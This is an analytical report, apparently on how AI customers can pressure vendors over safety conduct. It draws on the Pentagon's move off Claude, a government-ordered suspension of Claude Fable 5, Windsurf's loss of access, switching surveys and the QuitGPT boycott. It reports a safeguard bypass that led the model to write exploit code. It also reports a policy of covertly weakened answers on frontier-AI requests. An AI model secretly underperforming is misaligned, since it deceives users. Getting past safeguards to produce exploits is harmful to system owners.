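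Claude's value to the Pentagon also gave Anthropic some leverage. Hegseth's threat to force the company to supply the model showed how much he wanted it, as did its continued use in Iran after the designation. Users' reluctance to give it up probably slowed its removal. The Pentagon still did not accept the two restrictions. It was willing to go through a costly change of vendor, whereas a company in its position might have settled.

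The Pentagon may have been willing to leave at a loss because it deals with many suppliers. If it believed that yielding to Anthropic would encourage others to set their own limits, deterring them could be worth more than what it lost by giving up Claude. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. The D.C. Circuit's majority took a more favorable view of Hegseth's decision, but a large buyer can have an incentive to deter other suppliers whether or not acting on it is lawful. The invented buyer, with one $5 million account, has no such reason to leave at a loss.

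### A buyer that wanted fewer restrictions

The Pentagon left because it thought its vendor was too restrictive, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen if a company left because its vendor was careless. OpenAI could meet the Pentagon's demand within hours by accepting a broader clause, whereas a demand for more testing or better security would take any rival longer to meet.

The Pentagon objected to terms that Anthropic had written into its contracts and defended in public, so it also had no hidden breach to detect.

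The Pentagon's threat drew much of its force from powers that no private buyer has. A company can cancel its own contract and tell others why, but it cannot order its suppliers to stop dealing with the vendor or threaten to take the product by law. Even with those powers, the Pentagon did not get the two clauses removed. The lesson for an ordinary buyer is mostly practical. A very large organization removed a deeply embedded model in about seven months, given firm orders from the top and several other vendors willing to supply a replacement.

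## The nineteen-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude. By contrast, on June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer within hours of receiving a government order. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Until then, customers who had not decided to leave Anthropic had to work without one of its models, which takes less preparation than making a credible threat to leave the company altogether.

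### What stopped working

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners that defend computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, including those living in the US or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut out all users because it could not check their nationality in real time.

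The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, and access ended that evening. Software that called either model got errors, and people in the middle of a session lost access. Anthropic's other models kept running, including Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable on general sale. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic apologized, told customers that its other models were unaffected and called the order a misunderstanding. It gave no date for the models' return and did not recommend a replacement.

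The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which also sells Claude through its cloud. The researchers found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) mentions reports that Amazon told Anthropic about this before telling the White House.

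Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30. The vendor had therefore changed its safeguards within three weeks, under pressure from a government that had taken its best product off the market. The size of the safety benefit is disputed. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and dozens of security executives signed a letter calling this ability normal for any model that writes secure code.

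### Where the work went

No public figures show how much of the interrupted work moved to Opus 4.8, how much went to rivals and how much was put on hold. Even anecdotes are scarce. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thought foreign customers might gradually move to models made in their own countries, but he made this prediction a few days into the suspension.

Opus 4.8 was probably the most common substitute. Customers could reach it with the same credentials under the same contract, and many must have been using it the week before. According to Anthropic, the classifiers in Fable 5's safeguards were also already passing requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions. A customer's software had therefore probably handled answers from both models.

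Moving to a rival would have taken more work than staying with Anthropic and brought no obvious gain in quality. Constantin (2026), in *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5*, reported that Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 on every major benchmark when Anthropic withdrew it. An Anthropic executive had said that Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 and other frontier models by 10 to 20 points. Customers therefore had to accept a weaker model whether they stayed or left.

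A customer that expected Fable 5 to come back stood to lose little by waiting. Suppose the invented buyer already had a live second vendor, whose model was worth $1 million a year more to it than Opus 4.8. Using that model for nineteen days would have gained the buyer about $52,000, while finishing the move would have cost it $1 million. Customers did not know how long the suspension would last. Linthicum expected Anthropic and the government to settle their dispute within 48 hours, and anyone who agreed with him had even less reason to move.

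Most customers also had only three days with the model before the suspension, too little time to tune many prompts, retrain staff or win a security team's approval. A few had started earlier. The payments company Stripe reported that during early testing Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A company that had planned more such projects around Fable 5 lost a valuable tool, but it could postpone the work. The suspension is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if a vendor withdrew a model its customers had relied on for a year.

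### Continuity and leverage

Continuity is a buyer's ability to keep working when a model becomes unavailable. It differs from exit leverage, although a company can prepare for both by having a second model ready. If the invented buyer had moved its application from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, its customers would have received their refunds, but Anthropic would have kept the account and had no more reason than before to listen to the buyer's safety concerns.

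| Backup | If the vendor withdraws one model | If the vendor cuts off the buyer | Effect on exit leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same vendor | Work continues | Work stops | None |
| The same model through a cloud provider | Work stops if the withdrawal covers the cloud | Work may continue | Little |
| A rival's model, already tested | Work continues | Work continues | Raises it if leaving would be worthwhile |
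| An open model that the buyer runs | Work continues | Work continues | Raises it if the results are good enough |

Buying Fable 5 through a cloud provider did not protect customers from the June suspension, because the order applied wherever Anthropic sold the model. When the controls ended, Anthropic announced a date for restoring the model in its own products but said only that it would return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

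A rival's model is a better backup, but the same government could restrict several American vendors at once. Anthropic argued that applying the standard used against Fable 5 to the whole industry would essentially stop all new frontier releases. *The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026) reports that Michael Pelosi of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, concluded that a business should have sole control of the "off switch." Cohere competes with Anthropic and has an interest in making this argument, but an open model that a company runs itself comes closest to providing that control.

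A strong rival may have won customers better terms soon after the suspension. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions only briefly and then charge for it by use. In July it announced that the model would stay in its more expensive plans, at half of their usage limits. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) credits competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning that few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. This is one observer's inference and concerns price, but Opus 4.8 could not have put the same pressure on Anthropic.

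### Complaints about stored data

Customers had begun objecting to Fable 5's terms before the government intervened. Anthropic said at launch that it would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, even when customers used the model through another company's cloud. It planned to use this data to catch misuse that shows up only across many requests, such as an attacker trying hundreds of versions of a forbidden question. It promised not to train models on the data and to record every time an employee looked at it.

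Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule changed nothing for most users and affected only organizations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data. These included banks, hospitals and law firms with strict duties of confidentiality. Microsoft reportedly restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the policy, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. Microsoft kept selling the model to its customers, as The Free Press Journal noted.

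Anthropic conceded in its June 12 statement that the policy carried "real costs for us with customers." In September it announced an alternative. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system the company designed with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest US banks. Anthropic's software still scans a rolling record of each customer's activity for signs of misuse, but customers can keep the record in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and have their own staff review anything suspicious.

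There is no public evidence that customers canceled their contracts over retention. Some refused to use Fable 5, which was much easier than canceling because they had built nothing around the new model and could keep using Anthropic's older ones, so there was almost no switching cost. They also had a strong reason to refuse, since breaking confidentiality rules could expose them to penalties. Anthropic wanted to sell them its most expensive general model. According to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar arrangement a month earlier, which may have added to the pressure.

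This is a clear case of customers changing a vendor's safety conduct without leaving, although they wanted less intrusive monitoring. The final design may preserve most of the protection. In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 with no data retention, even though it maintained that effective detection requires storing data. Customer influence can thus lead a cautious vendor to relax a safeguard, even though it could also make a careless vendor more careful.

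### Hidden limits on AI research

A second complaint concerned deliberately weakened answers from Fable 5. The launch announcement said that Opus 4.8 would handle requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities, and that users would see a notice each time. A fourth restriction appeared only in the model's 319-page system card, a document describing its tests and safeguards. When someone asked for help developing frontier models, such as building the systems that train them, Fable 5 would give a weaker answer without telling the user.

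*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but researchers and developers accused it of secret sabotage within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "appalling," and even some AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic objected. By the next day, Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the limits visible.

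Anthropic later said it had hidden the limits because users can probe visible limits for weaknesses, so visible ones take longer to make robust (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) states that such requests now go to an Opus model, like those on the other restricted subjects. Anthropic therefore stopped hiding the restriction but kept it, although Willison had wanted it removed entirely.

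Public criticism won this concession in about a day, and Goldman does not report that any customer left. Many of the critics would have had little leverage as individual customers, but together they could damage the reputation of a company that sells itself on safety. The concession was also fairly easy for Anthropic to make. Users would probably never have discovered the limits from the answers alone, so the complaint depended on Anthropic's disclosure. Any customers who stopped using Fable 5 in protest would be hard to identify now, because everyone else lost access two days after the apology.

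### Windsurf's loss of Claude

A vendor can also cut off a single buyer. Windsurf made a code editor that let programmers choose among several companies' models, of which Claude was one of the most popular. On June 3, 2025, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had given the company less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all of its direct access to the Claude 3 family, including the widely used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet.

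OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. A few days later, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that it was short of computing capacity and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships. Windsurf had done nothing unsafe, and there was no government order.

Windsurf stayed in business by buying some Claude capacity from other companies that hosted the models, offering Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount, and letting customers connect their own Anthropic accounts. Users still faced shortages, and those on the free plan lost Claude unless they connected their own account. These alternatives gave Windsurf no leverage over Anthropic, which had already decided that it did not want Windsurf's business. Windsurf regained its access in July 2025, after the OpenAI deal collapsed and the AI coding company Cognition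 bought Windsurf instead.

### Hours to withdraw, months to leave

Anthropic needed a few hours to withdraw Fable 5 and less than five days to cut off most of its supply to Windsurf. Buyers take far longer to switch. Tursio took a couple of months to migrate its prompts the first time. According to Roytburg, the Pentagon announced in mid-June, about three and a half months after President Trump's order, that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Claude. The rest took until October, which suggests that the easier systems went first.

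A vendor runs the model on computers it controls or supplies it through a few partners, so it can refuse requests centrally without knowing what customers use the model for. But a customer that wants to stop using the model has to replace it in every system that depends on it.

Anthropic's standard 30 days' notice narrows this gap only a little, and a government order can override it. The invented buyer's $4 million switch would take forty people five months, even if they could divide the work perfectly. If the buyer already had a second vendor running, the remaining $1 million of work would take them more than five weeks, which is still longer than the notice period.

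## How often companies switch AI vendors, and how much one customer matters

The invented buyer's $4 million is one estimate of the cost of leaving a vendor. Surveys and usage records from 2025 and 2026 show how real companies view switching and how often they do it. Companies mostly cite price and quality as their reasons, but a company that can leave over price can usually leave over safety too. Anthropic's financial filings from the same period show how much losing a customer would cost the vendor.

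### What buyers say about switching

The IBM Institute for Business Value surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries between February and April 2026. According to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*, 71% said switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult. But 91% said they did not fully understand how their organization depended on its AI vendors, models and infrastructure, so many were probably guessing about how hard switching would be.

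A survey for Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, found executives much more confident about switching. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* (Flanigan, 2026) gives the sample as 500 US executives in the text and 542 in the methods note. Among respondents, 89% said they could change AI vendors within four weeks, and 13% said within a day. Two-thirds had already tried to migrate. Of those, 42% reported a smooth transition, and the other 58% said the move failed or took much more effort than expected.

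These results are compatible, since a difficult move can still take less than a month. Zapier's respondents may also have been thinking of simpler products, because the survey covered any AI vendor they paid. If Zapier put both questions to everyone, at least 27% of the sample had struggled with a migration and still thought they could complete one within four weeks. Some of them may have learned from the first attempt, as Tursio did.

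In a Harris Poll survey of 600 chief information officers, 81% expected to rely on two or more language model providers in 2026, and 55% had already switched models at least once, mainly to save money. Dataiku, which commissioned the survey, sells a platform for using many models. The switches could include replacing one OpenAI model with the next, and most of the model changes that Kim found in public code were of this kind.

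Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed executives at 100 very large companies for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They found that 81% used at least three families of models in testing or production, up from 68% less than a year earlier. They also write that switching costs are rising, but they don't measure them. Their evidence is that many OpenAI customers still use older models that "work well enough," which may only mean those customers are satisfied.

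All four sponsors have a reason to emphasize lock-in. Zapier and Dataiku sell tools that make switching easier, and IBM sells AI software and advice. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, which is worth more if its customers are likely to stay.

Executives may also overstate what they would pay to avoid lock-in. In IBM's survey, 72% said they would accept 20% higher costs for more flexibility in choosing vendors. For the invented buyer, that would be $1 million a year, twice the estimated cost of a live second vendor. In Zapier's survey, only 44% said they used several vendors to spread their risk.

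### What buyers do

Usage of OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one interface, shows how customers actually behave when changing models takes very little technical work. However, OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market by one estimate, and large companies often buy through cloud providers or negotiated contracts.

New models spread quickly there. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that the initial jump in a new model's use leveled off within weeks. In a larger study that December, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) reported that none of the ten most popular models at the time had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI had each held the largest market share at some point in the year.

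Much of this movement was between models from the same vendor, so no vendor lost a customer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Fradkin found that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell while use of rival models barely changed. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern across the Sonnet family.

Some customers also stayed with a particular model. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) tracked how many users of each model were still using it in later months. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of the users who adopted Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active in the fifth month. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, argue that the first model to solve a customer's problem becomes hard to replace because the customer builds systems around it. Their data contain no prompts or answers, so they cannot tell whether customers stayed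 for this reason or because they liked the model.

Lower prices drew fewer customers to open models than one might expect. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled about 80% of the text on OpenRouter, although they cost six times as much on average as open ones. Open models usually matched the leading closed models on standard tests within months. Nagle and Yue could not tell whether customers stayed because of switching costs, brand loyalty, poor information or distrust of foreign models. The reason matters for safety, because customers who stay out of trust might leave after a scandal, while those who would have to rebuild their software might stay.

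Open models have since gained a much larger share. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July. But weekly use of these closed models nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, because total traffic grew almost eightfold. Other models gained mostly by attracting new work, though some companies did leave closed models. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

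A locked-in buyer can also put pressure on a vendor by withholding new work. The hypothetical buyer would have to pay $4 million to move its existing application, but it has not started building its next project and can give that to a safer vendor at almost no extra cost. A fast-growing vendor depends heavily on new work, so buyers can do it some harm this way without leaving.

Payment records also show business spending shifting between vendors. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) cites data from Ramp, which processes corporate card and bill payments. In August 2026, 43.8% of the US businesses in Ramp's index paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI. In September, OpenAI's Astra overtook Anthropic's Fable in share of spending. Kharazian (2026) expects cheaper models to slow both companies' growth among businesses, in *AI spend is being pulled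 in two different directions*. Ramp's data leave out many large enterprises, and a payment does not show whether a company is trying a model or depends on it.

Marshall reports an August 2026 VentureBeat survey that asked 169 organizations with at least 100 employees which platform they mainly used to coordinate their agents. Of the 75 that used OpenAI's agent tools, 52 had made them their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. The ranking is not very reliable, because respondents chose to take part and the leading platform changed from one wave of the survey to the next as the sample changed. The more useful result is that 28 of the 45 organizations using Anthropic's tools did not rely on them as their main platform, and may have had a good deal of work to do before they could switch to them.

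### Several vendors but no replacement

A company can use several AI vendors and still be unable to readily replace one of them. Suppose the invented buyer keeps its customer-service application with its present vendor, gives its programmers a second vendor's coding tool and searches contracts with a third vendor's model. It would count as a multi-vendor company in any survey. But if it wanted to leave the first vendor over a safety breach, nobody would have tested the other two models on refunds. Already using those two vendors would save the buyer only about $0.3 million of the $4 million.

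Many companies seem to use vendors in this way. In the survey by Wang, Kahl and Xu, OpenAI led in customer support and Anthropic in software development. Of the executives IBM surveyed, 73% said their company used several vendors intentionally, but 69% said independent decisions by business units had contributed to it. If a sales department and an engineering department each choose their favorite model, that alone does not give either one a backup.

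Demirer and colleagues found that the share of companies using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of those companies still sent more than 90% of their work to one model, which the researchers interpret as a sign of experimentation. But the invented buyer's live second vendor also handled only a tenth of its conversations, so a small share could mean either a trial or a working backup. A second model is a backup only if it does the same task and comes from another vendor, and the researchers counted models, not vendors.

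### What a vendor loses when a customer leaves

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned stock market listing, shows how widely its revenue is spread. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that the five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than 10%. In 2025, the two largest had each provided 12%.

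Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), an annual rate of $68 billion. At that rate, a customer would have to spend $680 million a year to account for 1% of revenue. The five largest customers together accounted for 21% of the quarter's revenue, according to an amended filing summarized in Sacra's *Anthropic*.

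| Customer | Yearly spending | Share of Anthropic's annual rate | Departures needed to remove 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented buyer | $5 million | 0.007% | 136 |
| A very large company | $50 million | 0.07% | 14 |
| Average of the five largest | $2.8 billion | 4.2% | A quarter of one customer's work |

The invented buyer is not unusually small. Anthropic had about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and by Sacra's figures they averaged about $2.2 million. AI spending is much more uneven across all businesses. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports that the top 1% of US businesses spent more than 600 times as much per employee in July as the typical one.

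Fast growth can also make a customer's departure hard to notice. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. Losing a customer that paid $50 million a year would reduce quarterly revenue by $12.5 million, which growth at that pace would replace in about five hours.

The filing also gives a rough idea of how much revenue stricter conduct might cost Anthropic. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its nine-month revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these violations may have been unrelated to safety. If Anthropic removed all such customers at the request of a group of buyers, it would lose about as much revenue as it would get from 44 to 62 customers paying $50 million a year.

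### Firm prices and scarce capacity

Frontier vendors have not had to bargain hard for most individual customers. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought, and that OpenAI is more flexible. In Demirer and colleagues' data, closed models' prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations, weighted by use, compared with 10.5% for open models.

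Competition still affects prices. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) described customers' alarm at their bills and quoted one executive who called the risk of companies moving to cheaper models "existential." Anthropic estimated that price reductions then lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Some argue that open models can hold down closed vendors' prices even if nobody moves to them, because the vendors know that customers could.

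Customers can exert this pressure without organizing because each wants a lower price. Many may not want to pay for safer conduct, so a vendor that cuts prices to keep them may have no similar reason to test its models more carefully.

A shortage of computing capacity further weakens a customer's threat to leave. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) attributes the loss, which followed a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter, to expensive computing that Anthropic bought on short contracts. If a customer left, a vendor in this position could rent less of that capacity, even if no other customer was waiting for it.

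Capacity shortages can also limit which vendors a buyer can switch to. Within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions because it could not meet demand, according to Taboga. A buyer that wants a credible alternative may need to reserve capacity with a second vendor as well as test its model.

Each departure would cost a vendor more if it had too much capacity. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, much of which it must pay for even if its customers use little. Many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. If the invented buyer left and its capacity stood idle, the vendor would lose nearly all of the $10 million in fees over two years, instead of half. Just over ten such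 departures, rather than just over twenty, would then outweigh the $100 million cost of changing its conduct.

Anthropic was not obviously close to this point in late 2026. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that AI spending among Ramp's customers rose only 1.65% in October but still reached a new peak. Anthropic has also been reducing its exposure. According to Kahn, it increasingly offers companies cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending that they cannot cancel. Revenue under contract but not yet earned grew from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September. A buyer that accepts such an offer gives up its freedom to leave at will, so it should ask in return for a right to leave over safety.

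### Large intermediaries

A few buyers are each big enough to matter to a vendor. Many of them are intermediaries, which build models into products that other companies use. An intermediary can move all its customers' work by rewriting its software once, as Microsoft can with parts of Copilot, so its switching cost is likely to be much smaller relative to its spending than the invented buyer's.

Intermediaries also have commercial reasons to prepare alternatives to their AI vendors, which may start competing with them. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a rival legal product. The coding company Cursor built one of its own models on an open model from Moonshot. These companies could make the same moves over a vendor's safety conduct, but probably only if their customers demanded it.

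Cloud providers accounted for an even larger share of Anthropic's revenue, 48% in the first nine months of 2026, McEachran reports. The filing evidently counts the companies that use Claude as the customers, since a handful of clouds could not provide 48% of revenue with each below 10%. If one cloud stopped selling Claude, Anthropic would lose less than that cloud's full share of sales, because many of the companies buying through it could buy from Anthropic or another cloud instead.

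Amazon and Google could still put great pressure on Anthropic because they also supply much of its computing power. But both have invested in Anthropic and earn money from its growth, so damage to its business would hurt them too. They might prefer to raise a safety concern in private. Smaller companies that buy through them therefore can't assume that their influence will help.

### What buyers would need to act together

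Smaller buyers could try to match an intermediary's size by acting as a group. They would first have to agree on a demand they could check, such as that the vendor publish an outside evaluator's report before each major release, and on who decides whether the vendor has complied. Each member would need a tested alternative, and the rival vendors would need enough capacity for everyone who left.

A conditional pledge could reduce the free-rider problem but would not remove it. In the earlier example, the vendor would change its conduct if 21 buyers would otherwise leave. Suppose 21 buyers are each asked to sign a pledge to leave, which binds them only if all 21 sign. Each signature is then decisive, so a buyer needs to weigh outsiders' losses at only just over 0.03 of its own, the figure given earlier. If the vendor believed the pledge and gave way, nobody would have to pay to switch. With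 hundreds of possible signatories, however, each could again hope that 21 others would sign.

Competition law limits what such a group can do, especially when its members compete with each other. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements not to buy from a supplier. Courts do not treat every group boycott as automatically illegal, but they are stricter when the members have market power or control something that competitors need.

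A good motive may not protect organizations that act together from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The Court had protected a civil rights boycott of Mississippi businesses in 1982, but those boycotters were seeking equal treatment, not a commercial advantage. A group of banks that demanded safer models would fall between these cases, and its legal position would be weaker if it also asked for lower prices.

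European law leaves more room for joint purchasing. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a buying group is unlikely to have market power if its members' combined share is no more than 15% of the market where they buy and no more than 15% of the market where they sell. A group of small firms from different industries could probably stay below those limits. A country's largest banks might buy only a small share of the world's AI services but together hold far more than 15% of their own market.

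The pledge is most persuasive to the vendor if it binds members to leave, but binding them also makes it legally risky. Companies can avoid much of the risk by sharing the cost of an audit, or by letting a trade association publish a model safety clause that each company decides separately whether to use. They should not exchange prices or plans to leave. More than 100 customers influenced Anthropic in a similar way when they helped it design its alternative to storing their data. They did this through consultation, without any public agreement to leave together.

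## Customers who threatened to leave an AI vendor over its conduct

OpenAI has twice faced large numbers of customers who threatened to leave, or did leave, for reasons other than price or quality. In November 2023, businesses feared the company might collapse after its board dismissed its chief executive. In early 2026, consumers canceled ChatGPT, first over political donations and then over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Neither group objected mainly to how OpenAI tested or secured its models, so both cases are indirect evidence of how customers respond to a vendor's safety conduct.

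### The leadership crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and by the following Wednesday Altman had a deal to return. Over the weekend after his dismissal, more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic, according to The Information, which cited one unnamed source for the number. Others approached Google's cloud business and Cohere.

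Customers that contacted OpenAI's rivals had not necessarily left. Many were considering Microsoft's cloud, which ran copies of OpenAI's models, so they would have changed suppliers but kept the same technology. Fortune (2023) reported that others were thinking of leaving Microsoft's cloud for Amazon's or Google's. Charlie Dolan, whose company DSQ Solutions was considering a move to Microsoft, said it had originally chosen OpenAI for its "perceived stability." *What OpenAI customers should do amid potential staff mutiny* (Wahba, 2023) relayed similar advice to "plan for the risks."

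After his return, Altman told staff in a message that OpenAI published that the company "did not lose a single customer." He had reason to reassure them, and no outside count confirms the claim. But Dotan (2024) also found, in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Turmoil Pushes Customers to Diversify*, that companies were preparing alternatives to OpenAI but not dropping it outright. Walmart's leaders reminded some technical staff to build on the company's own platform, which could switch between models, instead of going directly to OpenAI. The chief executive of Aviatrix, a networking company, checked that its products did not depend on OpenAI and kept using ChatGPT.

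OpenAI therefore lost at most some future work because of the crisis. The crisis also led to a new board, an independent review of the events and a non-voting board seat for Microsoft. The staff's threat to resign, and Microsoft's willingness to hire them, explain these changes better than the customers' phone calls. The new chair, Bret Taylor, mentioned customers among the groups whose trust the board hoped to earn, but no customer is known to have asked for a particular reform.

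The customers wanted continuity, which can conflict with safety. A board that dismissed a chief executive for taking reckless risks would alarm them as much as OpenAI's board did. If customers respond to any upheaval by calling a rival, they make it harder for a vendor's board to intervene.

### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

The QuitGPT campaign began before OpenAI had a classified contract with the Pentagon. Its organizers started it after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. In February 2026, TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported more than 17,000 pledges. At the end of that month, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused the military's terms, and the agreement gave the campaign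 a much larger audience.

The numbers that circulated afterwards measure very different things:

| Figure | Who produced it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | Organizers, February | People who pledged that they had canceled or would cancel |
| 4.5 million | Organizers, later | People who joined through the petition or social media |
| 295% | Sensor Tower, February 28 | One-day rise in removals of the ChatGPT app in the US |
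| More than 200,000 | Organizers | Paid subscriptions they believe the campaign ended |

The largest figure, an earlier count of four million, is the least informative about cancellations. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* explains that the count drew on website signatures, app data and the number of times people shared posts. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a forum post about the historian Rutger Bregman's support for the campaign, pointed out that only one of several boxes on the sign-up form was for people who had canceled a subscription.

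The organizers estimated that 200,000 people canceled a paid plan because of the campaign. They gave that figure in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the whistleblower-support group Psst.org, which had not verified it. Even if the estimate is right, fewer than one in twenty of the people they count as members canceled a paid plan because of the campaign. At $20 a month each, those subscribers would have paid OpenAI $48 million a year, about as much as ten accounts the size of the invented buyer's.

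App data from the weekend of the agreement support the same conclusion. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported figures from the research company Sensor Tower. On February 28, Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. Over the next few days, removals averaged three times the previous month's level. Yet the number of Americans using ChatGPT each day was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Many of those who deleted the app may have used it rarely, and deleting it does not cancel a subscription.

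### How long the effect lasted

The surge in app removals faded over the next two months. According to Sensor Tower data cited by Futurism, removals were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. Part of this year-on-year increase was to be expected, since far more people had the app.

Claude's gains lasted longer. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that Claude's share of daily users among leading chatbot apps rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March, and Apptopia later put it at 13.1% for April. In surveys by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, the share of US adults who had used Claude in the past week rose from 3.0% to 4.3% during March and April. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that by June Claude had 75% more paying consumers than in January.

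It is harder to say how much of this was a reaction to the Pentagon agreement. ChatGPT's share of daily users had already been falling for months, from almost 52% in September 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026. It fell to 38.7% in March and barely moved in April. Claude's share had also more than doubled between January and February, mostly before the agreement. The dispute with the Pentagon gave Anthropic a lot of publicity, and some new users may have come because they had just heard of Claude.

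Most paying customers stayed with OpenAI. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still paying for it, compared with 72.5% of those who had also paid for Claude. The true figures may be lower because the method can miss cancellations. There is no earlier period to compare them with, and some of the people who left would have done so anyway. Among those who had paid for both, a quarter ended up paying only for Claude and 5% only for ChatGPT. People with a second subscription had already tested an alternative, like the invented buyer with a live second vendor, but they may also have been less attached to ChatGPT from the start.

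### What OpenAI changed

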